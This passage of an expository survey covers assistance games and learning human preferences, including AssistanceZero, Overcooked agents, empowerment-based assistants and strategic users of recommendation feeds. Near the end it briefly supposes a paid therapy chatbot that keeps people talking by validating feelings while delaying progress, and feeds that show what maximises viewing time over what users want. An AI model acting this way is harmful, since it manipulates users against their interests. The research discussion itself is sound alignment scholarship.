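5. Add the network's value estimate to the rewards collected along the way, and use the total to update the averages for the actions that led there.

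After the last simulation, the assistant favours the action the search chose most often. The predictions change along each branch, so the search can find that waiting to see what the person does is better than guessing.

The search estimates the reward for the assistant's action using the network's belief about the plan before the action, but for the simulated person's action it uses the belief afterwards. Suppose the network gives a 30% chance that stone belongs at some location. If the assistant places stone there, its expected reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the person places it, her action is evidence about the plan, since she can see the blueprint. The network might then give stone a 95% chance, which makes the expected reward 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

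Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants in 1,000 games, using houses that had not appeared in training and a simulated person who imitated real players:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's place and break actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

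AssistanceZero did just as well when it chose actions from the network's policy output alone, without searching during the game. Its advantage over PPO therefore comes from what the network learned in training, not from extra computation while playing.

### Which model of a person to train with

An assistant that works well with a simulated person may still fail with a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared eight human models of three types.

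The two reward-based models are trained to score as many points as possible, one using PPO with some added randomness, which approximates the Boltzmann model, and the other using AlphaZero. Imitation models predict what a real player would do next, given the plan and the game so far. Combined models use piKL, a tree search guided by an imitation model, to find actions that earn reward among those a person would be likely to take.

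The recorded data came from only five people and 18 sessions. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. The imitation and combined types each had three models, one based on the solo sessions, one on the assisted sessions and one on all 18.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured prediction using cross-entropy, the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the action the person took. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%, and 12.23 corresponds to about 1 in 200,000. The table gives the cross-entropy for solo sessions and the share of the house that each model completed when building alone. The imitation and combined models shown are those based on all 18 sessions.

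| Human model | Cross-entropy | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Combined (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-based models build far too quickly and predict individual actions very poorly. The imitation model predicts best but builds too slowly, probably because its errors accumulate. One odd move can lead to a situation the recorded players never faced, where the next prediction is likely to be worse.

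The combined model predicts almost as well and builds at close to human speed. The speeds are close partly because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the constant c in the model's search with human speed in mind. After five minutes, the model had completed 60% of the house with c = 10, 44% with c = 30, the value they chose, and 36% with c = 50.

They then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight. Without an assistant, the median number of place and break actions across the eight simulated people was 241. With assistants trained on the reward-based models, it was 227 for PPO and 212 for AlphaZero. It was between 190 and 204 with assistants trained on the imitation models, and between 176 and 182 with those trained on the combined models. The poor results of the reward-based models fit the earlier point about overestimating β, since an assistant trained only with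 near-perfect players may infer too much from a mistake.

Players in the recordings seem to have acted much the same with a helper as without one, which suggests that they did little to teach the helper without being asked. On the assisted sessions, the imitation model based on solo play had a cross-entropy of 2.15, compared with 2.06 for the model based on assisted play. However, nine sessions of each kind are too few to rule out occasional signals to the helper, and the helper was another person rather than an AI.

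### The assistant with real players

Laidlaw and colleagues used the assistant trained with the combined model based on all 18 sessions for their study with people. With a person simulated by that model, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the number of actions the person took from 245 to 179.

For comparison, another assistant was trained by imitation, in a process modelled on the early stages of training a language model. Its network first learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a player's actions without seeing the plan. It then learned to copy the human helper from the recorded sessions. With the same simulated person, it built only about 3% of the house and saved the person about four actions.

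Laidlaw and colleagues recruited sixteen participants and gave each a different house. Each participant built the house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with the imitation-trained assistant and with an expert human player. None of the helpers had seen the house before, and the researchers did not tell participants which helper they had.

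Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. The 90% confidence intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 points on either side of these means. Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone.

Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one case, the assistant had built the stone walls one block too high. When the participant broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant started breaking the others. The plan output makes this kind of inference possible, because one correction can change the predictions for many locations.

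The gap between the two AI assistants is large enough to be convincing even with 16 participants, but it doesn't show that assistance games are better than imitation in general. The imitation-trained assistant had only nine sessions of human help to copy. The study also didn't include an assistant trained with RLHF, which would have required people to compare single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. The participants were also following a blueprint from the experimenters, whereas someone designing their own house may not have a complete plan, or may change it along the way.

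Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to language models by treating messages as actions. One language model would play a user with a task the assistant can't see, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because its reward would depend on the hidden task. Its usefulness would again depend on how closely the simulated user resembled real users.

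### Why the assistant needs assumptions about people

Some assistants avoid estimating what the person wants, but any that infer it from behaviour need a human model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the model and the preference cannot both be learned from behaviour without further assumptions.

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the decision procedure that turns the reward function into a policy. An observer who knows the person's whole policy π can accept any pair for which p(R) = π. Every reward function has such a planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return π. The person's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. An assistant that makes no assumptions also can't keep its worst-case shortfall small. Whatever it does, some reward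 function that fits the behaviour would make its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

In the example of the wall that was one block too high, suppose the person breaks the extra block with probability 0.73 and leaves it with probability 0.27. The Boltzmann model produces these numbers with β = 1 if breaking the block is worth 1 to her and leaving it is worth 0. It produces the same numbers with β = −1 if breaking it is worth 0 and leaving it is worth 1. In the second case, she wants the higher wall but tends to act against her own wishes, so a helpful assistant should put the block back. If the signs of β and all her rewards are reversed in every situation, the two explanations always predict the same behaviour, so watching her for longer would not show which one is right.

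A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and they find three absurd explanations that are very simple:

- The person has no preferences and merely follows the policy.
- Her only wish is to do exactly what she does at each moment.
- She dislikes everything she does and always picks the worst action by her own standards.

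Each of these needs only a description of the policy and a few extra lines of code. They argue that a reasonable explanation is longer because it must also specify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. For example, experiments have found that people pay different amounts for the same goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number. Such an explanation would have to specify how large this bias is for each person and product.

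That part of the argument is informal and open to doubt. If people do combine goals with imperfect planning, a reasonable explanation could be long and still be the shortest one that reproduces their behaviour. But this wouldn't solve the problem of reversed signs. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds very little to the program, so simplicity can favour the right explanation only slightly, and observing more behaviour can't increase that advantage.

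Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that preferences can be inferred from enough data and a few modest assumptions. In the wall example, it is enough to assume that β is positive, meaning that people are more likely to choose what they prefer. They also point out that people routinely judge each other's preferences and often agree, so people must already share assumptions of this kind.

Other data can narrow the possibilities further, given some assumptions. In one of their examples, Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob, who is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. Watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards would help to separate these explanations, as would evidence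 of whether she was thinking about the cards or his behaviour. Both tests assume that she acts sensibly on her beliefs.

The Minecraft study gets around the problem differently, by giving each player a plan. The experimenters therefore knew the goal and could learn how people act when pursuing it. The assistant then used that knowledge to infer plans it couldn't see. This works if the players tried to follow their plans and if people pursue their own goals in much the same way as assigned ones.

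An assistant that models a person's irrationality well can learn more about her preferences than it could if she were rational. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person always moves away from a hole, whichever of two rewards she values more, so her choice reveals nothing about her preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the one she values more, so an assistant that knows about her optimism can infer which one that is.

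### Predicting a partner in Overcooked

The cooking game Overcooked provides evidence about how much a model of human behaviour helps when everyone already knows the goal. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a version in which two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. At the time, programs had beaten expert players at Go and other competitive games by practising against copies of themselves, but Carroll and colleagues argued that this training, called self-play, would work less well for cooperation.

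They reason that a program benefits when its opponent makes a mistake but suffers when its partner does. In one of their examples, a program chooses a move that will earn at least 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, it chooses a move that will earn 8 points if its partner does the right thing. When the partner makes a mistake, the program gets only 1, the worst possible result.

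To test this, they recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They used half of the games to build an imitation model for training and the other half to build a simulated person for testing. Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the simulated person. An agent that had practised with the imitation model did considerably better. With real people it kept a smaller advantage in most kitchens, even though the imitation model predicted those people much less accurately.

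A planner that treated the imitation model's predictions of human behaviour as exact sometimes did much worse than one that assumed a perfect partner, because the players got stuck. An agent therefore has to cope with errors in its human model.

Later work showed that the practice partners don't have to be copied from people. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents. In one kitchen, an agent that had practised with a varied set of computer-generated conventions scored higher with these players than an expert human partner did. Such an agent still has a kind of human model, because it is trained on the assumption that people will behave somewhat like one of its practice partners.

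Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) go further in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* by making the prediction explicit. Their agent, PIP, also practises with artificial partners. One part of its network estimates where the partner is when they are out of sight, and another predicts what they will do, both in the next few steps and over a longer period. The agent uses these estimates to choose its actions.

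The researchers tested PIP with 66 people in Burrito-PO, a similar cooking game in which each player sees only a 7 × 7 area around them. Each participant played with PIP and with two earlier agents, in random order and without knowing which was which. Participants scored highest with PIP, ranked it first most often and rated it best in all six survey categories, which included predictability and adaptability.

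Tests with 12 simulated partners suggest that prediction was an important part of the reason. In the most open of the four kitchens, PIP scored 249 on average, compared with 182 for a version without the two kinds of prediction. The predictions helped most with the partners who were out of sight most often. But in a kitchen that forced the players to depend on each other, PIP scored 25.4 and the best earlier agent scored 24.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

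PIP's task is easier than inferring a preference, because both players know what earns points and the agent only has to predict how its partner will try to earn them. It needs something like AssistanceZero's prediction of the person's actions, but not its prediction of the plan.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows how an agent can fail when its partner also has a preference. In a version of Overcooked with both onions and tomatoes, a person who dislikes onions tries to make tomato soup. An agent that has practised only with partners who play for the highest score adds onions to the pot anyway, producing a mixed soup that scores no points. The paper proposes adding practice partners who prefer tomatoes, even though that preference lowers the score.

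## Helping repeatedly without estimating the preference

The Minecraft assistant predicts a plan that it cannot see. An assistant that finds out how well each round went can do without such a prediction and simply learn which responses pay off. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, analyses a game of this kind. It has many rounds, and each round has three steps:

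1. The person sees her current preference θ, which may differ from the one in the last round, and acts.
2. The assistant sees her action but not θ, and responds.
3. Both observe a shared reward between 0 and 1, which depends on her action, the response and θ.

The assistant learns the score for its own response, but not what another response would have scored. This is still much more information than the assistants in the earlier games had, since they never saw the score. In practice, the person might have to supply the score by giving an honest rating after every round.

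In an invented example, a person wants curry on 50 of 100 evenings, salad on 40 and toast on 10. She can either chop a tomato, which helps with curry and salad, or slice bread, which helps only with toast. The assistant then responds by making one of the three dishes. The right dish is worth 0.8, and useful preparation adds 0.2.

If the person always prepares an ingredient the meal needs, she chops a tomato whether she wants curry or salad. The assistant does best to make curry when it sees a tomato, because she wants curry more often, so she never gets salad. They do better if she slices bread when she wants salad, even though salad doesn't need bread, and the assistant makes salad whenever it sees bread.

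| Assistant's rule | Reward when she wants curry | When she wants salad | When she wants toast | Total over 100 evenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato: curry. Bread: toast. | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 68 |
| Tomato: curry. Bread: salad. | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 84 |
| None needed, because it knows what she wants | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Her actions both prepare the food and signal what she wants, and here it is worth wasting some bread to send a better signal. But she has only two signals for three wishes, so the assistant will make the wrong dish for at least one wish, whatever code the players use. The best code gets only toast wrong, because toast is the rarest wish.

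### Measuring success by regret

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the players with the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. The person's policy gives an action for each preference, and the assistant's policy gives a response for each action. Assistance regret is the reward that the best pair would have earned over the same rounds, or a set share α of it, minus the reward that the players actually earned:

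R = α × max Σ r(π_H, π_A; θₜ) − Σ rₜ.

Here rₜ is the reward received in round t, the sums run over all T rounds, and the maximum is over all pairs of policies π_H and π_A. In the dinner example, the best pair earns 84, so players who earned 70 would have a regret of 14 with α = 1. The benchmark is 84 rather than 100 because no pair of policies can earn 100. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

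### How the players learn a joint plan

The dinner example has only 2³ × 3² = 72 pairs of policies, few enough to check every one. With 20 preferences, 10 actions and 10 responses, there are 10³⁰ pairs, too many to check.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this search by treating the assistant's policy as a list of action-response pairs, with one response for each action. Given a list, the person's best policy is to pick the pair that earns the most for each preference, so the players only need to find a good list.

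Such lists have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. A new pair adds at least as much to a short list as to a longer list that includes all the same pairs. For instance, a list with only "bread, then salad" earns 34 over the 100 evenings. Adding that pair to a list that already has "tomato, then curry" raises the total from 58 to 84, a gain of only 26. The gain is smaller because the tomato was already some use on salad evenings.

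Efficient methods exist for problems with this property. The one used here starts with fractional lists, in which an action might have a weight of one half on each of two responses. It uses a smoother version of the reward, which makes the weights easy to improve round by round, and then rounds them at random to get an actual list. Suppose each of ten actions has a weight of one tenth on the response that a certain preference needs. Under the smooth reward, this is a complete success, but if the method rounded each action separately, all ten would miss the response with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With more actions sharing the same total weight, this probability approaches 1/e, or about 37%, which is why the method can guarantee only a share of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

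This would be enough if one planner controlled both players, but the assistant doesn't see the preferences, so it can't compute its half of the plan. The person's algorithm therefore computes both halves from her past preferences, and she plays her half. For each of her actions, the assistant keeps a separate learner that tries out responses and favours those that have recently brought the highest reward. The assistant never estimates θ, and needs only its own possible responses, her action and the reward.

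Each time the person's plan changes, the assistant has to learn again. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore use a planning method that tends to keep its last choice, and they reuse the same random numbers for rounding, so the list changes only when the weights do. The plan then changes only about √T times in T rounds. An assistant that tracks p changes loses on the order of √(T × p), which is T^(3/4) when p is near √T.

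If the players agree on a code beforehand, this falls to T^(1/2), up to logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on that rate. Before the first round, they choose a random string of actions that means "a new plan follows", long enough that the person is unlikely to play it by accident. When the plan changes, the person plays this string and then spells out the assistant's new policy in further actions. If the dinner game lasted 1,000 evenings, the string would take 20 evenings and the policy another four. On those evenings she would chop or slice as the code required, whether or not it helped with dinner.

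Under the T^(3/4) guarantee, halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds, compared with about four times as many under the T^(1/2) guarantee. In both cases, the shortfall is measured against 63% of the best joint reward. In the dinner example that is 53, which is less than the 60 an assistant would earn by ignoring the person and making curry every evening. So the guarantee is not very informative in a small game, but it is useful because it also holds in games far too large to search.

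### Why no efficient method can promise more

The 63% limit comes from the problem itself, not just from this method. In a game where the person's actions are only signals and each response satisfies some set of preferences, the assistant can use at most k responses if she has k actions. The players therefore have to choose k sets that together cover as many preferences as possible, which is the maximum coverage problem. Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some k sets cover everything from cases where no k sets cover even slightly more than 63%.

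An efficient learner with a better guarantee could make this distinction. Someone could run it on randomly chosen preferences for long enough and then check the policies it had played. If some k sets covered everything, one of those policies would score well above 63% with at least some fixed probability. If no k sets covered much more than 63%, no policy could score that high. RP is the class of problems with a fast randomised test like this one, which never gives a false yes and finds a true yes with at least a fixed probability. The existence of such a learner would therefore imply that RP = NP, which few computer scientists expect. This is a worst-case result, so players may well do better in a particular game.

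### When preferences react to the play

The person's preferences may change in any way, as long as the changes don't depend on what the players have done. Without that condition, regret can grow in proportion to T.

Suppose there are three wishes and two signals, and the players earn 1 if the assistant picks the right wish and 0 otherwise. The assistant can be right about a wish more than half the time only if some signal leads it to pick that wish with probability above 1/2. Each signal can do this for only one wish, so in every round there is a wish for which the players succeed at most half the time. If that is always the wish that comes up, they earn at most 1/2 per round on average. One of the three wishes must have come up in at most a third of the rounds, so a fixed code for the other two would have earned at least 2/3 per round. The players therefore average at least 1/6 less per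 round than the best fixed code, however long they play.

That shortfall is measured against the full benchmark. The three-wish case shows no failure against 63% of the benchmark, since 63% of 2/3 is only 0.42. The same argument does rule out this weaker guarantee when there are at least five wishes and one fewer signal than wishes. The argument also assumes that preferences change in the worst possible way. But the guarantees also don't cover someone who wants salad because she has just had curry three times, even though she isn't trying to defeat the assistant, or people whose tastes change because of what a system shows them.

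### What the method asks of people

The guarantees hold only if the person runs her algorithm too. She has to know the reward for every combination of action and response, update a set of weights after each round, and follow the resulting plan even when another action would be more useful in that round. No one has tested this with people, and it is hard to imagine anyone doing it by hand. Software could more plausibly play her part, but it would need to know her preference in every round, which is the information the assistant lacks.

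The time required is another difficulty. If we set the unstated constant in the T^(3/4) bound for the dinner game to 1 and ignore a logarithmic factor that would only make the bound larger, the bound on the average shortfall takes more than nine million evenings to fall below 0.1. Actual learning could be much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The assistant's half is more practical because the person doesn't have to run an algorithm. If she sticks to any fixed rule, the assistant's learners eventually respond to it nearly as well as possible. In the dinner example, someone who always does the useful preparation would end up with about 68 per 100 evenings, compared with 84 available with good signals and 53 in the guarantee.

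### Increasing the person's influence

An assistant can also try to help without seeing the person's reward. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment, which is roughly the number of different future states she can reach. For example, a robot can open two doors for her without knowing which one she wants to go through. They tested this approach with real users and noted that such an assistant can't outperform one that knows the goal.

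Their way of estimating empowerment, from the spread of outcomes after random actions, works poorly in complex environments. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced it with a quantity they call effective empowerment. It is based on the average of

log [P(future state | current state, her action) / P(future state | current state)],

added up over time, with later moments counting for less. This measures how much her present action reveals about what will happen. If she goes left or right equally often and ends up in different places, it is 1 bit. If a box blocks both ways and she stays where she is, it is 0. If she goes left nine times out of ten, it is 0.47 bits, because the measure depends on what she actually does and not on everything she could do.

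To estimate this ratio, they train a network to recognise which future states really followed from a given moment, once with the person's action as an input and once without it. The difference between the two scores becomes the assistant's reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. The assistant has to observe the person's actions but doesn't need to know her goals.

Myers and colleagues also proved that high effective empowerment over a long enough horizon guarantees a minimum average reward for the person, if the person follows the Boltzmann model, can eventually reach every state, and has preferences spread evenly over all states. The average is over possible preferences, so the theorem implies little about a particular person who cares about only a few outcomes.

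They tested the method, ESR, with simulated people. In a grid world where the assistant moves blocks out of a person's way, it did about as well as *AvE* with two blocks and much better with more. They also used three Overcooked kitchens, where the simulated person imitated human players:

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | *AvE* | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
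| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR scored highest in all three kitchens. But the assistant that inferred rewards did no better than random actions in two of them and much worse in the third, so it was a weak baseline. The results show that increasing the human's influence can help, but not that it works better than inference done well, as in AssistanceZero.

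### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. When a programmer writes something predictable, such as the standard opening of a loop, her action reveals little about how the program will turn out. The assistant should write those parts and stop when she has a real choice to make.

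The Empower method trains an assistant using only finished text. It cuts a program at a random point and uses a language model to calculate the probability of the text that follows. It then finds the longest continuation whose total probability is above a threshold, and trains the assistant to produce that continuation and stop. The threshold was about 80% for tests with simulated programmers and about 6% for tests with people, who tended to prefer the lower threshold in a pilot.

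Predictability is only a rough guide to influence. A variable name can be hard to predict without affecting what the program does, yet Empower would treat choosing it as an important decision. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation approximates an upper bound on empowerment.

A language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. Empower solved more of them than assistants trained to stop after a fixed or random number of tokens (short pieces of text). With one assistant model, its success rate was more than twice that of the best alternative.

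They then asked 18 people to work on Python problems with two assistants. One used Empower, and the other was the same model without this training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
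| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants clearly preferred Empower, but these figures imply that they accepted about 17 of its suggestions each, compared with about 21 from the untrained model. They seem to have valued fewer interruptions more than extra code. The comparison can't separate the effect of stopping at decisions from the effect of simply training on programs. The evidence that separates them comes from the simulated programmers.

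### When more influence is not what a person wants

Myers and colleagues point out that a goal can reduce a person's options. A family with a child has fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage people from having children for that reason.

An assistant can also increase the wrong kind of influence. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can give her either controls that reach any of the goals or a board of seven switches that affect nothing she cares about. The useful controls allow 13 different histories, or about 3.7 bits (log₂ 13), because she can reach one of four goals at one of three steps or reach none. The board gives her eight choices at each step, including doing nothing,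 so it allows 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits. A robot that maximises her possible influence, measured in these bits, therefore gives her the board.

This example doesn't apply directly to effective empowerment, which counts only the influence she uses. If she ignored the switches and kept trying to reach her goals, the board would score zero and the robot would choose correctly. But it could still choose the board if she liked flipping switches.

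Another of their examples does apply. Suppose a panel with two buttons gives a person the outcome she wants 90% of the time. If someone swaps the wires, she gets the other outcome 90% of the time and never the one she wants. Her actions are as closely tied to the results as before, so effective empowerment is unchanged unless she notices and adapts.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose measuring how likely the person would be to reach each of many possible goals if she pursued it. The switch board and the swapped wires both score poorly on this measure. The robot still doesn't have to estimate which goal she has, but it needs a list of possible goals and, once again, a model of how she would pursue each one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that a robot could exploit the choice of goals on the list.

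More influence for one person can also mean less for another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants in 400 small grid worlds, each with a user and a bystander. Maximising the user's influence left the bystander with less influence than acting at random did in 27% to 56% of the worlds, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants that inferred the user's goal did so in 49% to 96%. The difference between the two approaches was largest when the assistant could freeze the bystander in place, perhaps because the assistant pursuing the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference. In a preliminary test, maximising the sum of both people's influence often protected the bystander, but the user reached fewer goals.

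## A recommendation feed and a user with conflicting motives

The assistants in the earlier games were meant to help someone. A commercial video feed is usually meant to keep people watching, because viewing time brings in advertising revenue. It learns what to show from clicks and viewing time. Users who know this may choose what to open partly to influence later recommendations. The user and the feed are then playing a game, but unlike the players in an assistance game, they don't share a reward. The feed can therefore learn exactly what a user prefers and still show her something else.

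Viewing time is also a doubtful sign of preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models people whose choices in the moment conflict with what they want, so they may get very little from a long session. In that model, a platform can raise engagement steadily until its users suddenly quit. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that people's behaviour is a poor guide to their second-order desires, or their desires about what to want. Someone may watch a video only because it caught their eye, without preferring it to the alternatives.

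### Steering a feed that counts minutes

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks what it takes for such a user to steer the feed. In the model, her deliberate side, "system 2", decides whether to open a recommended item, and her impulsive side, "system 1", decides how long she stays. Each user has a type, which determines the value she gets from opening each item and her average viewing time. Her type is fixed within a session but may differ between sessions. For example, she might want calm music for work and a favourite singer in the evening.

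Users move first by committing to a probability of opening each kind of item. The algorithm is given these probabilities for every type of user, but not the current user's type. It recommends an item, observes whether she opens it, updates its belief about her type by Bayes' rule and recommends another. It chooses items to maximise expected viewing time, with later viewing counting for less. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. Shirali argues that it suits platforms with enough data to work out their users' habits.

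In an invented example, a feed can offer a user either gossip clips or lectures:

| | Average viewing time once opened | Value to her deliberate side |
|---|---|---|
| Gossip clips | 20 minutes | 8 |
| Lectures | 10 minutes | 10 |

If she opens everything, the algorithm gets the most viewing time by showing her clips, even if it has correctly inferred that she prefers lectures. To change this, she has to open clips less often. If she opens them with probability f, each clip recommendation brings 20f minutes on average, so lectures bring more only when f is below 1/2. Turning down clips also reveals that she prefers lectures, because people who prefer clips always open them.

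But a refusal costs her the 8 she would have got from the clip. Suppose the feed starts with clips, and she refuses the first one and gets lectures from then on. Over T recommendations she receives 10(T − 1), compared with 8T if she had opened every clip. Refusing is better only if T is greater than 5. If r(b) is the value of the item she prefers and r(a) the value of the tempting one, the general condition is

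T > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)).

Shirali derives the same threshold for a user who discounts each later step by a factor γ and so has an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ). In the example, γ has to be above 0.8, which means a horizon of more than five recommendations. A user with a horizon of four would open every clip. Over 100 recommendations she would get 800 instead of 990, and the gap would keep growing. A more far-sighted user gives up something only at the start.

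The required horizon is longest when the two items are almost equally good. If clips were worth 9.5 to her, she would have to plan over 20 recommendations, even though she would lose only 0.5 each time she gave in. If clips were worth less than nothing, her deliberate side would refuse them immediately. The model therefore doesn't explain why people open videos they already expect to regret.

The threshold matters only when other users' behaviour outweighs hers. Suppose all users have the viewing times in the table and refuse whichever kind of item they like less. One response then reveals a user's type, so the algorithm's first choice affects only one step. Starting with clips gains 20 minutes from each user who prefers clips, and starting with lectures gains 10 minutes from each user who prefers lectures. The algorithm therefore starts with lectures if more than two thirds of users prefer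 them. In that case, she doesn't have to plan ahead, because the feed never shows her a clip to refuse.

### What a small costly signal changes

Suppose the platform adds a "not interested" button, and pressing it takes 1 unit of effort. The button reveals her type, so she no longer has to refuse clips to show it. She still has to keep clips less profitable than lectures, but she can do this by opening them slightly less than half the time.

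Her first step now brings about 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 instead of 0. Her total is 3 + 10(T − 1), which is more than 8T once T is above 3.5. The button has reduced the required horizon from 5 recommendations to 3.5. If pressing it subtracted less than 1 from her total, the horizon would be shorter still, falling to 3 if it subtracted almost nothing. The signal would still be believable then, because someone who prefers clips would gain nothing by asking for lectures.

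Shirali suggests the same analysis applies to a chatbot whose owner charges for each call. A student may benefit from a long conversation, while an engineer may want a quick answer. A therapy chatbot could keep people talking by validating their feelings while delaying real progress.

These results are purely theoretical. They assume that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows every type's strategy. Real users have to guess how the feed works, and may not think about it at all.

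### Evidence that people train their feeds

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people adapt their behaviour to what they believe about an algorithm. They built a music player and recruited 750 participants, of whom 657 remained after exclusions for technical problems, failed attention checks and extreme behaviour. Each participant could like, dislike or skip songs in two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random, so participants' actions did not affect which songs came next.

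The researchers varied only what they told participants. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half believed the study was about the general population's taste in music. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. A third group received no such information.

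People who believed that likes and dislikes mattered most liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who believed that listening time mattered most. The first group rated 2.9 more songs than the group given no information, and the second rated 3.0 fewer. Expecting personal recommendations led participants to rate 3.6 more songs, make 3.0 more skips within the first five seconds and click the player's other controls 6.9 more times.

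These participants weren't just doing what the experimenters seemed to want. The instructions about listening time didn't mention likes, yet people who read them gave fewer. No one had mentioned the other controls either. But one result fits the strategic explanation less well. If people used the information to get better recommendations, it should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no significant difference. Some participants may have been trying to help the algorithm learn.

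The evidence about listening time is also weaker. People who believed listening time mattered varied it more from song to song, but this effect was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. That is compatible with Shirali's assumption that people control what they click more deliberately than how long they stay.

Many people say they do this outside the laboratory. In the survey after the experiment, one participant reported giving a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated to hear more punk. ChatGPT classified about 47% of answers as describing deliberate steering, though its results varied considerably between runs. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata later surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025). Of these, 68 had deliberately interacted with content to shape their feed, and 62 had avoided interacting for the same reason. *Beyond Explicit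 and Implicit* (2025) summarises earlier research in which TikTok users followed accounts and shared videos to make their feeds fit their identities.

Steering therefore seems common. None of these studies measured whether people plan far enough ahead to meet Shirali's threshold, or whether steering gets them better recommendations.

### Why old data can mislead a new algorithm

If people adapt to the algorithm, the probability that they take an action depends on their beliefs about the algorithm as well as their preferences. A human model that fits their behaviour under one algorithm may therefore be wrong under the next.

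Cen and colleagues give the example of someone who enjoys a cat video but doesn't want a feed full of them. If she believes the platform tracks only likes, she may watch the video without liking it. A new algorithm that learned from her old viewing times would then give her the feed she was trying to avoid. The opposite mistake is possible in the lecture example. A far-sighted user refuses clips, so a later system might infer from her history that she places no value on them, when she values them at 8 and lectures at 10.

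Comparisons between algorithms have the same problem. If a new algorithm gets more likes, people may prefer its recommendations, or they may be working harder to correct them. In the music experiment, changing the instructions produced a difference of about 80% in ratings between two groups who heard songs from the same pool.

In a field experiment lasting about a week in 2022, a Chinese short-video platform promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It promoted them between 1 and 5 a.m. to a random 10% of its users, with at most one promoted reminder per user. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The reminders increased late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

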